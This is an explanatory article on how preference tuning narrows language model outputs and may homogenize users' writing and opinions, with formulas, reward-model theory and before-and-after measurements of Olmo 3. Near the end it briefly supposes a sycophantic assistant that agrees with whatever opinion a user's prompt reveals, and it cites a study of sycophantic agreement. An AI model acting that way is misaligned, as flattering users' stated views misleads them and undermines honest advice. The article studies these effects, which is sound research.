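# Does preference tuning make AI users write and think alike?

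## What preference tuning is and how homogenization is measured

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are language models trained to give answers people rate highly. Preference tuning is the part of that training that uses judgements about which of two answers is better. Many researchers suspect that it makes a model's answers to a question less varied, and that people who write and reason with the model's help then become more alike in their texts, ideas or opinions. This effect on people is called homogenization.

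The suspicion combines three claims: preference tuning narrows what models produce, assistants narrow what their users produce, and the first effect causes the second. The third claim is the hardest to establish, because the first two could both be true without being causally linked. Millions of people who take suggestions from a single source might become more alike however that source was trained.

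### From base model to assistant

Training starts with a base model, which only predicts text. Given some opening text, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and it writes a continuation by repeatedly drawing from those probabilities. A base model given a question may answer it, or may add more questions, as a page of exam questions would. It also reproduces the errors in its training text. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) points out that if half of all people believe a misconception, developers want the model to recognize it but not to assert it in half of its answers on the subject. Preference tuning is therefore meant to narrow the model's output somewhat, and the dispute is about what else it removes along with the errors.

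Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe the classic method in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They used it at OpenAI to turn the base model GPT-3 into an assistant called InstructGPT. They hired about 40 contractors and began with supervised fine-tuning, training the model to imitate example answers to about 13,000 prompts. According to *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), developers now often use millions of examples and mix human writing with text from other models.

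Contractors then ranked four to nine of the model's answers from best to worst for each of about 33,000 further prompts. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairwise comparisons. Any two contractors agreed about 73% of the time, so the preferred answer in more than a quarter of the pairs depended on who ranked them. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that the result fits the preferences of a specific group, mostly their contractors and researchers, and not any broader notion of human values.

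The comparisons then train a reward model, which predicts how highly raters would score an answer. The usual assumption, the Bradley-Terry model, is that each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a score $r(x,y)$, and that a rater prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,r(x,y_2) - r(x,y_1)}}$$

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen, and a one-point lead raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to about 73%. Training adjusts the scores so that the formula gives high probability to the choices raters made. The score depends on the prompt and the answer, not on the rater. If half the raters strongly prefer one answer and half strongly prefer the other, both answers get the same score, as they would if every rater were indifferent.

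In the last step the reward model stands in for the raters. The assistant-to-be answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more probable. In symbols, training looks for the model $\pi$ that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\right)$$

where $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the model as supervised fine-tuning left it. The second term is the KL penalty. It is zero while the two models give every answer the same probability, and it grows as $\pi$ favours answers that $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ would seldom have given. A larger weight $\beta$ holds the model closer to its starting point. Typical values lie between 0.01 and 0.1, according to Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*.

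Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the model near the kind of answers on which the reward model is accurate, and it is meant to preserve variety and prevent mode collapse, in which a model's answers concentrate on one or a few typical ones. Slocum and colleagues argue that this same penalty is one cause of the loss of variety. The penalty keeps the model close to the supervised model, not the base model, so even a strong penalty can at most protect the variety that remains after supervised fine-tuning.

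Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, pursues the same objective without a separate reward model. The objective has a known exact solution. In that solution the score of an answer equals $\beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$ plus a term that depends on the prompt alone, and since a comparison always concerns two answers to one prompt, the extra term cancels. The model's own probabilities can therefore do the reward model's work. For each pair, with $y_w$ the winner and $y_l$ the loser, training minimizes

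$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns a difference in scores into a probability. In practice this raises the probability of the winning answer relative to the losing one, and it does so most strongly for pairs that the model currently ranks the wrong way round.

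Preference tuning is now one of several stages in what the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls "post-training". It comes after supervised fine-tuning and before reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics. The developers of Olmo 3, an openly released family of models, followed this sequence (*Olmo 3*, 2025). The preferences don't always come from people. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), 125,000 of Olmo 3's preference pairs matched an answer from a large model with one from a model about a fiftieth of its size, and the developers counted the large model's answer as better. A GPT model judged another 125,000 pairs. When a model trained this way changes during preference tuning, the taste of human raters is at best an indirect explanation.

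### The causal chain and the comparisons it needs

The worry that preference tuning makes users write and think alike assumes that tuning narrows a model's answers, that users adopt those answers and so come to resemble one another, and that their text then trains later models. Any of these claims could be false even if the others are true, so each needs its own comparison.

To show that tuning makes a model's answers less varied, a researcher has to compare the same model before and after each stage of training, using the same prompts and sampling settings. Olmo 3 makes this possible because its developers released the intermediate versions. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, sampled 16 answers per prompt from each of 13 versions that share one base model. On tasks with checkable answers, they also measured variety among the correct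 answers alone, since losing a variety of wrong answers does no harm.

Without such a comparison, researchers can blame the wrong training method. In 2022 a researcher who posts as janus described striking mode collapse in OpenAI's model text-davinci-002 and attributed it to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* corrected this, explaining that OpenAI had not used RLHF on that model. It had used supervised fine-tuning on human demonstrations and on model answers that raters had scored 7 out of 7. Human preferences could still have contributed, since raters picked the examples. The model answers they picked came from earlier trained models, as Jan Leike of OpenAI explained in the discussion, so text-davinci-002 could also have learned those models' habits by imitation. The same can happen in newer models whose example answers come from existing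 assistants. A narrowing that appears during supervised fine-tuning may therefore come indirectly from preference tuning.

Researchers can measure whether users adopt a model's answers by recording what the assistant offered and what people kept. Padmakumar and He (2023), in *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, had writers compose short argumentative essays in an editor that logged every keystroke, which let them trace each character to the person or the model. But adoption alone does not make people alike, because if an assistant offers every user something different, they can accept all of it and remain as varied as before. To test for homogenization, researchers therefore compare the similarity among people who used an assistant with the similarity among people who did the same task alone.

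Even that comparison cannot attribute the effect to preference tuning. That requires comparing users of a tuned model with users of an untuned one. Padmakumar and He did this with 38 writers. In each session, a writer wrote one essay alone, one with the base model GPT-3 and one with the tuned model InstructGPT, in random order and on three different topics. This produced 300 essays, ten for each topic in each condition. Both models had the same sampling settings, and writers accepted suggestions from each at nearly the same rate, so a difference between the groups could not come from people using one model more.

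The design is still the right one, but its "untuned" model was probably not the exact parent of the tuned one. Padmakumar and He used davinci as the base model and text-davinci-003 as the tuned model. Readers of *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, a post by researchers at the AI company Conjecture, pointed out that text-davinci-003 descends from a different base model, code-davinci-002, and the researchers changed their comparison accordingly. The two groups of writers therefore used models that differed in their base as well as in everything OpenAI did afterwards. A cleaner experiment would use one base model and add a group whose assistant had only supervised fine-tuning.

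People can write alike without thinking alike. Essays that contain an assistant's sentences may resemble each other because of those sentences, even if the writers' own views and habits haven't changed. Padmakumar and He could partly check for this by analysing the passages that people had typed themselves. To show that an assistant makes people think alike, a study would also have to measure what they write or believe later, without the assistant.

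Padmakumar and He warn of a feedback loop in which later models train on homogenized text and then produce more of it. Testing this would require comparing two models that differ only in whether their training text includes writing by users of tuned assistants.

### Measures of diversity

A loss of diversity is visible only across many answers or essays, so all the measures below describe collections. *Generative AI mode collapse*, a note on the writer Gwern's website, says the problem persists partly because each answer looks good by itself.

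The simplest measure of diversity counts the different word sequences of a given length, such as two words, in a collection of texts and divides that count by the total number of such sequences. "The cat saw the cat" contains four two-word sequences, three of them different, so its score is 0.75. Longer texts repeat more of their sequences, which lowers the score for reasons unrelated to diversity. Karouzos and colleagues correct for length by dividing the number of different sequences by the number expected from random draws from the vocabulary.

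Homogenization between people calls for a comparison of their texts with one another. Padmakumar and He define the homogenization score of an essay $d$ on topic $t$ as its average similarity to all the other essays in the set $D_t$ on that topic:

$$\mathrm{hom}(d \mid t) = \frac{1}{|D_t| - 1} \sum_{d' \in D_t,\; d' \neq d} \mathrm{sim}(d, d')$$

The score for a whole collection is the average over its essays. If three essays have pairwise similarities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, the essays score 0.15, 0.2 and 0.25, and the collection scores 0.2. Any two English essays about screen time will share some words, so the score means little until it is compared between groups who wrote on the same topics. For $\mathrm{sim}$, Padmakumar and He used one measure of overlapping wording and another based on a language model's representation of the text. To get closer to the ideas, they also had a model reduce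 each essay to a list of key points and scored those lists. That model, gpt-3.5-turbo, is itself an assistant and may well have evened out some differences, but any such effect applied to every group.

Embedding distance captures differences in meaning. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, a vector $\mathbf{e}$, such that texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. For $K$ answers to one prompt, the average distance is

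$$D = \frac{2}{K(K-1)} \sum_{i<j} \left(1 - \cos(\mathbf{e}_i, \mathbf{e}_j)\right)$$

A value near 0 means the answers all have much the same content. Karouzos and colleagues also report the Vendi Score, which converts the same similarities into an effective number of different answers. For example, eight copies of one answer and eight copies of an unrelated answer score 2.

Answers can differ in wording without differing much in meaning, and vice versa. The Conjecture post measured how evenly a model spreads its probability over the next token, for instance when asked for a random number. One commenter objected that a model could vary its words freely while every story it told ended in a wedding party, and suggested using embeddings instead. One of the researchers replied that they had tried embeddings and given up because similar completions came out far apart. Embeddings may also place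 opposing claims close together, such as "taxes should rise" and "taxes should fall", which share a topic and most of their words. To detect disagreement, Karouzos and colleagues also run pairs of answers through a classifier for contradiction. They caution that none of these measures shows *which* perspectives have gone, since a model could lose a whole point of view and still keep a wide statistical spread.

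### A shared shift and a loss of spread

Opinions are easier to measure when people give them as numbers. The usual measure of diversity is then either the variance (the average squared distance from the group's mean) or its square root, the standard deviation, which is in the same units as the rating scale. Suppose five people rate their agreement with a policy from 1 to 7 and then consult an assistant.

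| What happens | Ratings | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 4 | 1.41 |
| Everyone moves up by 0.5 | 2.5, 3.5, 4.5, 5.5, 6.5 | 4.5 | 1.41 |
| Everyone moves halfway to 4 | 3, 3.5, 4, 4.5, 5 | 4 | 0.71 |
| Everyone moves halfway to 6 | 4, 4.5, 5, 5.5, 6 | 5 | 0.71 |

If everyone moves up by half a point, the assistant has persuaded people, but they disagree with each other as much as before. If everyone instead moves halfway to 4, the average stays the same while the spread halves (and the variance falls to a quarter). An experiment that reports only average opinion would show an effect in the first case, which leaves diversity unchanged, and miss the loss of diversity in the second.

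The last row is perhaps the most realistic model of an assistant with a position of its own. If each person moves a fraction $\lambda$ of the way towards the assistant's position $m$, the mean moves by $\lambda$ times its distance from $m$, and the standard deviation is multiplied by $1 - \lambda$. The loss of spread depends on $\lambda$ and not on $m$, so for the same $\lambda$, a moderate assistant homogenizes its users as much as an extreme one.

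The limits of the scale can produce a false appearance of this effect. If an assistant shifted all five people's views up by two points, the person at 6 could only answer 7, so the ratings would become 4, 5, 6, 7 and 7. The standard deviation would fall to 1.17 because the scale stops at 7, even though nobody's view had moved closer to anyone else's.

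## How one reward for everyone narrows a model's answers in theory

In preference tuning, each answer to a prompt gets one score, regardless of who is asking. If people disagree about which answer is better, a model trained on that score can give the more popular answer almost every time, even when the majority is slim. The formulas in the previous section let us calculate how strong this effect would be if training reached its exact optimum.

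### From a 60/40 split to a 98% answer

Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, $y_1$ and $y_2$, and a share $p$ of raters prefers $y_1$. With enough comparisons, the best-fitting reward model is the one whose predicted probability equals that share. The Bradley-Terry formula depends only on the gap between the two scores, so

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_1-r_2)}} = p \quad\text{and therefore}\quad r_1 - r_2 = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

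A 60/40 split gives a gap of $\ln 1.5$, or about 0.41.

Next comes the model that maximizes the reward minus the KL penalty. Consider the distribution

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}$$

where $Z$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting it into the training objective gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \beta \ln Z - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

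an identity that *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) also uses. The term $\beta \ln Z$ is the same for every model, and the last term is zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the optimum. Dividing the probability of one answer by that of the other removes $Z$, and putting in the reward gap gives

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2)} \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

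Slocum and colleagues proved this result for two answers, in the equivalent form $\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, p^{1/\beta}$. The result also applies to DPO, which has the same optimum.

If the two answers start out equally likely and raters split 60/40, the tuned model's answers also split 60/40 when $\beta = 1$. When $\beta = 0.1$, tuning raises the 1.5-to-1 odds to the tenth power, which is about 58 to 1, so the model gives the majority's answer about 98% of the time. The table shows how often the tuned model gives the majority's answer for other splits.

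| Raters who prefer the answer | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | over 99.9999% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |

Since typical values of $\beta$ lie between 0.01 and 0.1, the two right-hand columns are the relevant ones.

This narrowing also happens with more than two answers. Slocum and colleagues imagine a survey about the best way to reduce income inequality, in which 55% of people choose a higher minimum wage, 20% education and job training, 15% a universal basic income and 10% lower taxes on the wealthy. If these shares fit a many-answer version of the Bradley-Terry model and all four answers are equally likely before tuning, a model tuned with $\beta = 0.1$ recommends the minimum wage 99.996% of the time.

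The arithmetic also applies to trivial choices, such as Slocum and colleagues' example of two synonyms between which people have no strong preference. If raters split evenly, tuning leaves the model's starting ratio between the words unchanged. But if 52% of raters lean towards one word and $\beta$ is 0.01, the tuned model picks that word 99.97% of the time.

A given $\beta$ has these effects only when rewards are on the Bradley-Terry scale. Doubling every reward is equivalent to halving $\beta$, so a developer who rescales the rewards before reinforcement learning also changes what $\beta = 0.1$ does.

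Researchers disagree about whether the KL penalty causes the collapse. Slocum and colleagues argue that it does, but *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the collapse to maximizing expected reward, which the penalty only counteracts. The formula supports the second view in one respect, because weakening the penalty makes the collapse worse. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* that with no penalty, a 51/49 split in preferences is enough to make the model give the majority's answer every time.

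The complaint about the KL penalty is that a single weight, $\beta$, controls both a part that favours a wide spread of answers and a part that favours answers already likely under the starting model. A developer who raises $\beta$ to keep more spread therefore also keeps the model closer to the starting model's behaviour, including its faults. Slocum and colleagues propose giving the two parts separate weights.

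### Raters who disagree for reasons the reward model cannot see

A 60/40 split between raters shows that they disagreed, but not why. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects raters' choices but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the rater is.

Their example is a chatbot that advises high-school students on college admissions. Its developer asks customers whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Most customers come from richer families and would rather see something else. Suppose these customers make up 80% of the total and each loses 1 unit of benefit from seeing the information, while each of the other 20% gains 10 units. Showing it would then benefit students by 1.2 units on average. But the comparisons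 record only which answer each person preferred, so they show an 80/20 majority against it. If the chatbot was equally likely to mention the grant or omit it before tuning, then with $\beta = 0.1$ the tuned chatbot mentions it about once in a million answers.

With more than two answers, the pooled reward doesn't always favour the majority's first choice. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that it ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others on average. Suppose 60% of raters rank three answers in the order A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. A wins 60% of its comparisons with each of the other answers. B wins 40% of its comparisons with A but all of those with C, so it averages 70% and gets the highest reward. A small $\beta$ then concentrates the model on B, although most raters like A best. B may be a sensible compromise,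 since everyone ranks it first or second. But if raters had never seen C, A would have won, so the answer a model favours can depend on which alternatives its developer happened to include.

Pooling does no harm in some cases. Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that the pooled reward generally ranks answers by their average benefit if hidden context acts like random noise that affects every answer in the same way. The ranking can go wrong when an answer matters far more to some people than to others, as the grant information does. A better algorithm can't always fix this, because even unlimited comparisons may not contain enough information to recover the average benefits. It also isn't obvious that strong preferences should count in full, and Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

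Pooling also hides how each rater's opinions go together. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, note that without the raters' identities, infinitely many populations fit the same percentages. Suppose 60% of raters prefer the left-wing answer on taxes and 60% prefer the left-wing answer on policing. The pooled data are identical whether these are the same people or two groups that overlap only partly.

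Siththaranjan and colleagues found hidden context in HH-RLHF, a real dataset collected by the AI company Anthropic. Raters judged some pairs of answers by helpfulness and others by harmlessness, but a reward model trained on both is given no label showing which criterion was used. The researchers trained reward models that predict a range of scores for each answer instead of a single score. The text of the answers explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% for the two combined. They also tested ordinary reward models on prompts designed to trick an assistant into giving harmful answers. The model trained on the combined data scored the harmful answer above a safe one for 25% of these prompts, compared with under 4% for the model trained on harmlessness alone. The hidden context here was the raters' instructions, so the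 experiment shows that pooling can distort a reward, but it doesn't measure how much distortion comes from differences in raters' values.

### What the starting model contributes

The calculations so far assumed that both answers start out equally likely, which is rare in practice. Xiao and colleagues show that with an uneven start, the tuned model fails to match its raters' preferences even if the reward model is perfect and $\beta$ is 1. Suppose 60% of raters prefer $y_1$, but the starting model gives it only 10% of the time. With $\beta = 1$, the tuned model keeps most of the starting model's bias and gives $y_1$ only 14% of the time. Lowering $\beta$ weakens that bias but can exaggerate the majority's preference. With $\beta = 0.1$, the tuned model gives $y_1$ 87% of the time.

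In the extreme case, which Xiao and colleagues call preference collapse, the tuned model virtually ignores a minority's preferences. They show that this can happen at any $\beta$ if the starting model gives one of the answers almost no probability. To see how often starting models are this lopsided, they sampled pairs of answers from two small open models, OPT-1.3B and Llama-2-7B. In most pairs, the starting model gave one answer a vastly higher probability than the other, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. They suspect this is partly because the answers differ in length. An answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so longer answers are usually far less probable.

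This is weaker evidence about opinions than it may seem. A model can word the same opinion in countless ways, and the probability that it expresses the opinion is the sum of the probabilities of all those wordings. One particular defence of free trade may be a million times more likely than one particular criticism, even if the model defends and criticizes free trade equally often.

Another common explanation of mode collapse is the direction of the KL penalty. KL divergence is not symmetric, and the version used in preference tuning is often called "mode seeking" because a model that can't match every peak of a distribution tends to settle on one. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) argue that the problem lies instead in the target $\pi^*$, which the model is in effect trained to match. Under common settings, nearly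 all of the target's probability lies on one peak, so even a perfect training algorithm would collapse, and reversing the direction of the penalty would not reliably prevent it.

Small reward gaps can make the target narrow because their effect is exponential, but GX-Chen and colleagues show that the target can also be narrow when there is no gap. Suppose three proofs of a theorem are all correct and earn the same reward, and the starting model produces them in the ratio 90 to 9 to 1. The target keeps this ratio at every value of $\beta$. Training can remove wrong proofs, but it never makes the rare correct proof more common relative to the usual one. In this case the tuned model's narrowness comes from the starting model and is not an effect of tuning.

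The shape of the target depends on the reward, so "designed to mode collapse" is too strong as a general description. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* constructs a reward with a bonus for outputs that the starting model produces too rarely, and the optimum for this reward has two peaks in exactly the desired proportions. But a developer has to know those proportions in advance to build such a reward, and ordinary preference tuning gives no bonus for rarity.

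*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the KL penalty prevents mode collapse, but only under a very weak definition. Because the exponential factor is never zero, every answer that the starting model could give keeps some probability. An answer that a model gives once in a million times meets this standard, but someone who samples 16 answers will almost certainly not see it.

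### Raters' taste for familiar text

If answers with equal rewards keep their starting ratios, it is not obvious why tuning would reduce variety among equally good jokes. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) suggests that equally good answers get unequal rewards because raters prefer text that feels familiar, which the paper calls typicality bias. This fits older findings in psychology that people come to like things they encounter often and tend to judge text that is easy to process as truer and better. The mechanism would work even if all raters had the same taste.

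Zhang and colleagues model the reward as

$$r(x,y) = r_{\mathrm{true}}(x,y) + \alpha \ln \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x) + \epsilon(x)$$

Here $r_{\mathrm{true}}$ is how well the answer does its task, and $\epsilon$ is noise that depends only on the prompt. The middle term uses the answer's probability under a base model as a stand-in for familiarity, and $\alpha$ is the strength of the bias. Putting this reward into the formula for the optimum gives

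$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)^{1+\alpha/\beta}\; e^{r_{\mathrm{true}}(x,y)/\beta}$$

Any positive $\alpha$ makes the exponent greater than 1, so among equally good answers the likely ones become likelier and the unlikely ones rarer.

In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang and colleagues estimated $\alpha$ using HelpSteer, a dataset in which each answer has separate ratings for correctness and overall helpfulness. They selected 6,874 pairs in which both answers responded to the same prompt and had the same correctness rating. The answer with the higher per-token probability under a base model tended to have the higher helpfulness rating. They estimated $\alpha$ at 0.57 with the base version of Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 with that of GLM 4.5, each with a margin of 0.07.

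With $\alpha = 0.57$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the exponent is 6.7. If the starting model told two equally good jokes in a 60/40 ratio, the tuned model would tell them in a ratio of about 94 to 6. These figures are only illustrative, because the estimate of $\alpha$ uses average probability per token and helpfulness ratings, while the formula uses the probability of the whole answer and the scale of the reward model.

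The bigger doubt is whether $\alpha$ measures only a preference for familiar text. One of two equally correct answers can be clearer or better organized, and a base model may well assign it a higher probability. Some of the apparent preference for familiarity could therefore be a preference for good writing. Matching answers on clarity as well as correctness would help separate the two.

### When narrowing helps

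The same arithmetic that removes minority opinions also removes mistakes. Suppose 90% of raters prefer a correct answer to a common misconception, and the model is equally likely to give either before tuning. With $\beta = 0.1$, the optimally tuned model would give the misconception less than once in a billion answers.

Whether narrowing is an improvement therefore depends partly on why raters disagree. A 60/40 split may come from two groups with settled, opposite preferences, in which case a model that nearly always sides with the majority loses the minority's view. But it may also come from raters who want the same thing and sometimes misjudge it, in which case the majority is probably right. Slocum and colleagues acknowledge this. Raters of the HH-RLHF data disagree 37% of the time, and much of that may be noise. Their method worked best at a setting between standard tuning and full proportionality.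 Researchers cannot distinguish the two kinds of disagreement using a single round of anonymous votes, though asking the same raters again would help.

However, collecting more data does not remove the effect in preference tuning, as it can in supervised fine-tuning. In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) measure variety by the probability that two answers to the same prompt coincide. They prove that the gap between this probability for a model and for the population it imitates can't exceed the square root of the KL divergence between them. A model that imitates a varied population closely enough must therefore be about as varied as that population. With too little data, it can be too narrow or too varied, depending on the model and the dataset. In preference tuning, more data only brings the model closer to $\pi^*$, which may be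 much narrower than the population. Supervised fine-tuning preserves variety only if its example answers are varied.

Researchers also debate whether pooled preferences at least serve users well on average. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures this by "distortion", the worst-case ratio of the best average benefit a model could have given its users to the average benefit the tuned model gives them. A distortion of 1 means the tuned model does as well as possible, while a distortion of 5 means users may get only a fifth of the possible benefit on average.

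In Gölz and colleagues' analysis, each user's benefit from an answer lies between 0 and 1, and the user prefers answer $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability $\sigma(b(u(y_1) - u(y_2)))$. (They write $\beta$ for $b$, but it is unrelated to the weight of the KL penalty.) When $b$ is large, users almost always choose the answer that is better for them, even if it is only slightly better, so their choices reveal little about how much better it is. If each user supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below about $b/2$. Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for a model whose answers do at least as well as any rival model's in direct comparisons, achieves this bound. The worst-case distortion of RLHF and DPO is at least about $b$ without a constraint on how far the model may move from its starting point. With such a constraint, it can grow exponentially in $b$ or even have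 no limit, depending on how the developer chooses the pairs of answers to compare.

In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (ICLR 2026), Oko, Ulichney and colleagues reply that the exponential growth is not inherent in RLHF. They analysed a version that caps the rewards and found that the growth comes from a mismatch between the answers that raters compared and the answers that the starting model tends to give. If the two have the same distribution, distortion grows only in proportion to $b$, which is the best possible up to a constant factor. InstructGPT should come fairly close to this condition, because OpenAI's contractors ranked the model's own answers. Preference pairs taken from other models, like many of those used for Olmo 3, may be further from it.

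Low distortion is good for average benefit, but RLHF can achieve it and still remove nearly all disagreement from a model's answers. Imagine that 60% of users get a benefit of 1 from one answer and nothing from the other, while for the remaining 40% it is the reverse. A model that has collapsed completely and always gives the majority's answer provides an average benefit of 0.6. A model that gives the two answers in a 60/40 ratio provides only 0.52, because it gives people the answer they don't want more often. An assistant that learned what each user wanted would do best, with an average benefit of 1.

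### From the formula to real assistants and their users

The formula describes the result of ideal training, in which the model can represent any distribution and the algorithm finds the exact optimum. Real training stops earlier, and Xiao and colleagues note that early stopping reduces the bias somewhat. Predicting how narrow a particular assistant's answers are would require knowing its starting probabilities, reward scores and $\beta$, and how far its training went, so it is much easier to sample the answers.

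The formula also treats each prompt separately, so it can't predict how training on one question affects the answers to others. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, trained models to favour one side of a cultural divide, such as individualism over collectivism. The models then also favoured that side on topics absent from the training, and they became worse at taking the other side when told to. Training can therefore reduce a model's steerability as well as narrow its default answers. But Dierking and colleagues did not design this one-sided training to represent deployed assistants, whose training combines many objectives.

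It is even harder to infer how a narrower model affects its users. If a model splits its answers 60/40, two people who ask the same question get the same answer 52% of the time. With a 98/2 split, they do about 96% of the time. But people rarely ask in exactly the same words, and a sycophantic assistant may agree with whatever opinion a user's prompt reveals. Different users would then get different answers, even if the model's answers to any single prompt hardly vary.

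Even if everyone asks the same thing, tuning may account for only part of the homogenization. Take a large population with the same spread of opinions as the five people in the previous section, who rated a policy from 2 to 6 with a variance of 2. Suppose each person moves a fraction $\lambda$ of the way towards whatever position the assistant gives them. If the assistant's positions vary at random with variance $V$, the variance of people's opinions becomes

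$$(1-\lambda)^2 \times 2 + \lambda^2 V$$

Only the second term depends on how varied the assistant is. Suppose the assistant argues for a rating of either 6 or 2, and people move a fifth of the way toward it. The variance falls from 2 to 1.43 if the assistant splits 60/40 between the two ratings, and to 1.29 if it splits 98/2. So about four-fifths of the loss with the 98/2 assistant would have happened with the more varied one too, because everyone moved away from their own starting opinion. If people move halfway instead, the variances are 1.46 and 0.58, and most of the loss with the 98/2 assistant comes from its narrowness. $\lambda$ depends on how people respond to an assistant, which only experiments with users can measure.

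## Measurements of models before and after tuning

In the most detailed before-and-after comparison so far, Karouzos and colleagues found that Olmo 3 models lost most of their output diversity during supervised fine-tuning, before preference tuning began. Preference tuning also removed a good deal of diversity, but only from a model that still had some left at that stage.

### Three training routes from one base model

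The Olmo 3 developers trained the same 7-billion-parameter base model in three ways. The Think models write out their reasoning before answering, and the Instruct models answer directly. Both kinds went through supervised fine-tuning, DPO and then reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. For the RL-Zero models, they skipped the first two stages and applied only reinforcement learning to the base model, in six variants that differ in their rewards or length of training.

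The two longer routes also used different examples. Think learned from about 2.3 million answers written by only two reasoning models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. Instruct learned from about 2.2 million examples with a wider range of sources, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1.

Karouzos and colleagues tested every version on 15 tasks, including summaries, code, mathematics, stories and questions on contested topics. They mainly measured diversity by the embedding distance between final answers to the same prompt, ignoring any written reasoning. The table shows how much of the base model's diversity remained after each stage, averaged over the tasks.

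| Line | After supervised fine-tuning | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think | 38% | 34% | 38% |
| Instruct | 62% | 39% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | (skipped) | (skipped) | 93% |

The Think model lost 62% of the base model's diversity during supervised fine-tuning and another 4% during DPO, then regained 4%. The Instruct model lost 38% during supervised fine-tuning, 23% during DPO and 5% in the last stage.

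The Instruct row does not show that the model's supervised fine-tuning started from the Think model, after Think's own supervised fine-tuning, rather than from the base model. Diversity therefore fell from 100% to 38% with the first set of examples, rose to 62% with the second, and fell again at DPO. Supervised fine-tuning can evidently restore variety as well as remove it. Karouzos and colleagues think the number of sources explains the difference, which is plausible. But the two sets of examples also differed in format and content, and they did not vary the number of sources alone.

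RL-Zero's 93% is weak evidence for skipping the early stages. Those models kept their variety partly because training had changed them so little. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, they answered 50% to 61% correctly, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for Think.

The models' answers became less varied in meaning, although their lexical diversity mostly held steady or rose. Across all tasks, the effective number of different answers among 16 fell from about 3.4 in the base model to about 1.8 in the finished models. In stories by Think, the lexical score rose from 0.23 to 0.80 while the embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20, so a researcher who counted only word sequences would have concluded that training had made the stories more varied.

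Karouzos and colleagues also made the Think models answer without writing out their reasoning first, to test whether this reasoning made their answers alike. The answers became less accurate on hard tasks but no more varied, so the narrowing does not depend on the written reasoning. All versions ran at a temperature of 0.6, which favours likely words, although the developers recommend 1.0 for the base model. The base model would presumably have been more varied at 1.0, so the sampling settings probably made the measured losses of variety smaller, if anything.

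### Contested questions

Think lost even more diversity on prompts where people's values or beliefs differ. It lost 78% on PRISM, a collection of prompts written by people from many countries, often about contested topics, and 79% on TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions.

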